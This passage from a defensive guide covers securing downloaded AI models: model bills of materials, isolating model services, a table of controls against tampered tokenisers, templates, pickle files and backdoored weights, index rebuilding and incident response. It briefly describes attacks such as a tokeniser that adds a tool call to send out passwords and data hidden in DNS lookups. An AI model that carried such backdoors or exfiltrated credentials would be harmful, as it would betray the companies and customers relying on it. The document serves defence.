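When news of a malicious model breaks, a company first needs to know whether it uses that model anywhere. A bill of materials can answer this in seconds. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, both of which began with ordinary software and now have fields for AI models. A shortened CycloneDX entry for the appliance model could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
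  "name": "example-lab/appliance-embedder",
  "version": "5e18...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7c2..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Qwen/Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B"
    }]
  }
}
```

The entry records the base model, so a search for Qwen's model would also find this one. The full list should include the tokeniser, the template and the libraries that load the model. Research reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues found that language-model repositories often depend on software packages with known vulnerabilities.

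| Question during an incident | What the bill of materials can answer |
|---|---|
| Which products use this model? | All of them, if the list is up to date |
| Does the company have the same file under another name? | Yes, through its hash, unless somebody has converted the file |
| Which models descend from a flagged one? | Those whose publishers recorded the base model correctly |
| Which servers have a vulnerable version of PyTorch? | All those whose software is on the list |
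| Was the model running on 12 March? | Nothing, without a separate deployment log |
| Did it steal anything? | Nothing |

A large company can load its lists into GUAC, an open-source tool. According to Nesbitt, GUAC connects bills of materials and attestations so that people can search them when a vulnerability becomes public. OpenSSF reported plans to use GUAC to generate bills of materials for models too. A company with three models can use a spreadsheet instead, as long as somebody updates it with every deployment.

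### Limiting what a model can reach

The dishwasher company can take the database password away from the embedding service by moving the indexing of new cases to a separate program that contains no downloaded artefacts. This program reads the cases, sends the text to the embedding service and writes the returned vectors to the index.

| Process | What it could reach before | What it can reach now |
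|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | Database password, vector index, internet | The texts it receives and its own model files |
| Reranking service | Everything the embedding service could | The email and 50 cases, and its own model files |
| Drafting service | Registry token, server disk, mail system, internet | The email and five cases, and its own model files |
| Case program, with no downloaded artefacts | Did not exist | Database, vector index, mail system and the three model services |

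The model services accept requests from the case program but can't open connections to the internet or to other internal systems. The company should also block DNS lookups, because malicious code can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. The services no longer need the registry token, because their files come from the mirror before they start. Each service runs in its own container under its own user account, so code in the reranker can't read the embedding service's memory or files.

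The model files and the rest of the container are read-only, apart from a small temporary folder. This would prevent a compromised service from altering the tokeniser or template it loads at the next start.

The company also opens unfamiliar formats during intake on a temporary machine without customer data, so that the production service opens only the approved safetensors files. This separation doesn't protect production from a model that needs remote code, because that code keeps running there. If the company can't avoid such a model, the service needs the strictest isolation, preferably its own virtual machine. Containers on one server share an operating-system kernel, and one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of its container.

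Even perfect isolation can't correct a model's output, so employees still need to check drafts.

### Which control works against which risk

In this table, "stops" means the control blocks the risk if the company applies it properly. The last five columns assume the harmful content was already in the version the company chose.

| Control | Misleading name | Changed version | Pickle | Remote code | Tokeniser | Template | Hidden behaviour |
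|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the link from the publisher's website | Stops | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Pinned commit and private mirror | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Signature over all files from the expected publisher | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Scan for malware and suspicious templates | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
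| Safetensors only | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Refusing remote code | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Comparison with the original tokeniser and template | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
| Behavioural tests | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
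| Isolated process | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

Following the publisher's link helps against most risks because the known campaigns used impostor or little-known accounts. A signature reduces the risk of hidden behaviour because it rules out swapped weights and other tampering by anyone who can't sign as the publisher, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was there when the publisher signed. It also only reduces the risk of a changed version, because the publisher can sign a bad update.

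Refusing remote code is rated only "reduces" because flaws in Transformers and Diffusers let code run even with the remote-code flag off. The Transformers attack had to download its code from a second repository, so running the service without internet access would have blocked it even before the flaw was fixed. Scanning is also rated "reduces" for remote code, which is generous because Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag the fake Qwen2 scripts or the AI agent's second model.

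Behavioural tests cannot protect against malicious code in pickle files or remote code, because that code has already run by the time the test begins. Isolating the model reduces every risk by limiting the damage. For example, a tokeniser that adds a tool call to send out passwords will fail if the model runs in an environment with no passwords or outside network connection.

Nothing in the table stops hidden behaviour. A company worried about it has to rely on its choice of publisher and on people or other software to check the results.

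### Replacing an embedding model

Suppose the company approved the appliance model anyway and later learns that someone tampered with it. Replacing a language model mostly means testing another one and changing a setting. Replacing an embedding model also means rebuilding the whole index, because each model maps text to vectors differently.

One model might place "leaking" at (1, 0) and "noisy" at (0, 1), while another does the reverse. Each works well alone. But if the first model embedded the archive and the second embeds a new email about a leak, that email has a cosine similarity of 1 with the noisy cases and 0 with the leaking ones. The database reports an error if the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, but otherwise it returns useless results without warning. Fine-tuning also moves the vectors, so even going back from the appliance model to Qwen's original requires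 a new index.

For a large archive of 10 million passages with an average of 300 tokens each, and a server that processes 50,000 tokens a second, the sum is:

10,000,000 × 300 = 3,000,000,000 tokens

3,000,000,000 / 50,000 = 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours

Two such servers would need a little over eight hours. At the same passage length and speed, the dishwasher company's 200,000 cases would take 20 minutes. Reading the texts from the database and building the search index take more time, and testing the replacement will probably take longer than computing its vectors. If each vector has 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, the vectors for 10 million passages take up about 41 GB, so the company needs room for a second set during the change.

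In a planned replacement, the company builds the new index beside the old one, adds new cases to both and switches all searches at once. It keeps the old index for a few weeks in case the new model performs poorly. After an attack, the company should turn off the old model immediately and let staff use keyword search until the new index is ready. Both methods require the original text, because nobody can reliably recreate it from the vectors.

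### Passwords and past answers

If the harmful model could run code, the company has to assume that the attacker has every password and token within the process's reach. It should first disconnect the service and save its disk and logs as evidence, then replace the credentials from a different, clean machine. Replacing them before disconnecting the service could expose the new ones to the malicious code. The company must also cancel the old tokens and open sessions and check the logs for any use of them. With the isolated setup, the embedding service had no credentials, so this step would be short.

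In the original setup, the service could also write to the index, so an attacker might have planted or altered cases. Computing new vectors from altered text would preserve the damage. The company should restore the case texts from a backup made before it installed the model, then add and check the newer cases.

The company also needs to decide which past drafts to distrust, starting with every draft produced between the model's first day in production and its removal. To narrow that set, the company needs a log of the model versions used and the cases the search returned for each draft. Without this log, it can only go by dates.

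At 3,000 emails a week, a model that ran for three weeks affected up to 9,000 drafts. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 300 hours. The company can start with replies that contain web addresses, refund promises or instructions involving electricity. If those make up a tenth of the total, the first round takes 30 hours. The company can also run the old emails through the replacement model and first review those for which the two models returned very different cases. Models that nobody has tampered with also return different cases, so a difference only helps to set the order of the review.

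A model's wrong answers can stay in the company's archive after the company replaces the model. The archive consists of closed cases, so a false repair instruction that an employee sent in March may turn up in April as an example for the drafting model. The company has to correct or remove such cases before it indexes the archive again.

### What a small team can manage

A company with two developers is unlikely to run this whole process for every model, and the national agencies' guidance leaves organisations to decide which measures to prioritise. For a small team, the most useful steps are among the quickest. It can choose a safetensors model from the original trainer that doesn't need remote code, save one exact commit to its own storage, and run it without access to passwords or the internet. This might take a day for the first model and less for later ones. Building a test set of 100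 emails is worth another day because the team can reuse it for every update.

A small team can postpone formal bills of materials and its own signing system. Behavioural tests become more important if the software starts sending replies without an employee's approval.

An integrator can also let a larger company do some of the checking. Red Hat's *Predictable AI announcing January and February validated model batches* describes models that the company signs and distributes in safetensors format, with a basic vulnerability scan of the containers that hold them. This removes several of the risks in the table, but the scan checks for software flaws and wouldn't find a backdoor in the weights.

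A team can also avoid downloading models by sending its text to a hosted service. The provider then runs the weights, tokeniser and any remote code on its own machines, so a malicious pickle file can't reach the team's passwords. But the provider receives every customer email, and the team usually can't check which files produced an answer. The provider may also have downloaded the model from a public registry, as Google's and Microsoft's platforms did in the Unit 42 tests. A contract can help, and New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest terms that restrict the use of customer data for training, grant audit rights and require continuity of service.

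A team that has nobody to update a server is probably safer with a well-run hosted service than with a neglected server of its own. But if the provider retires an embedding model, the team has to rebuild its index by the provider's deadline, because after that it can't compute matching vectors for new emails. A team with its own copy of the model can keep using it until the new index is ready.
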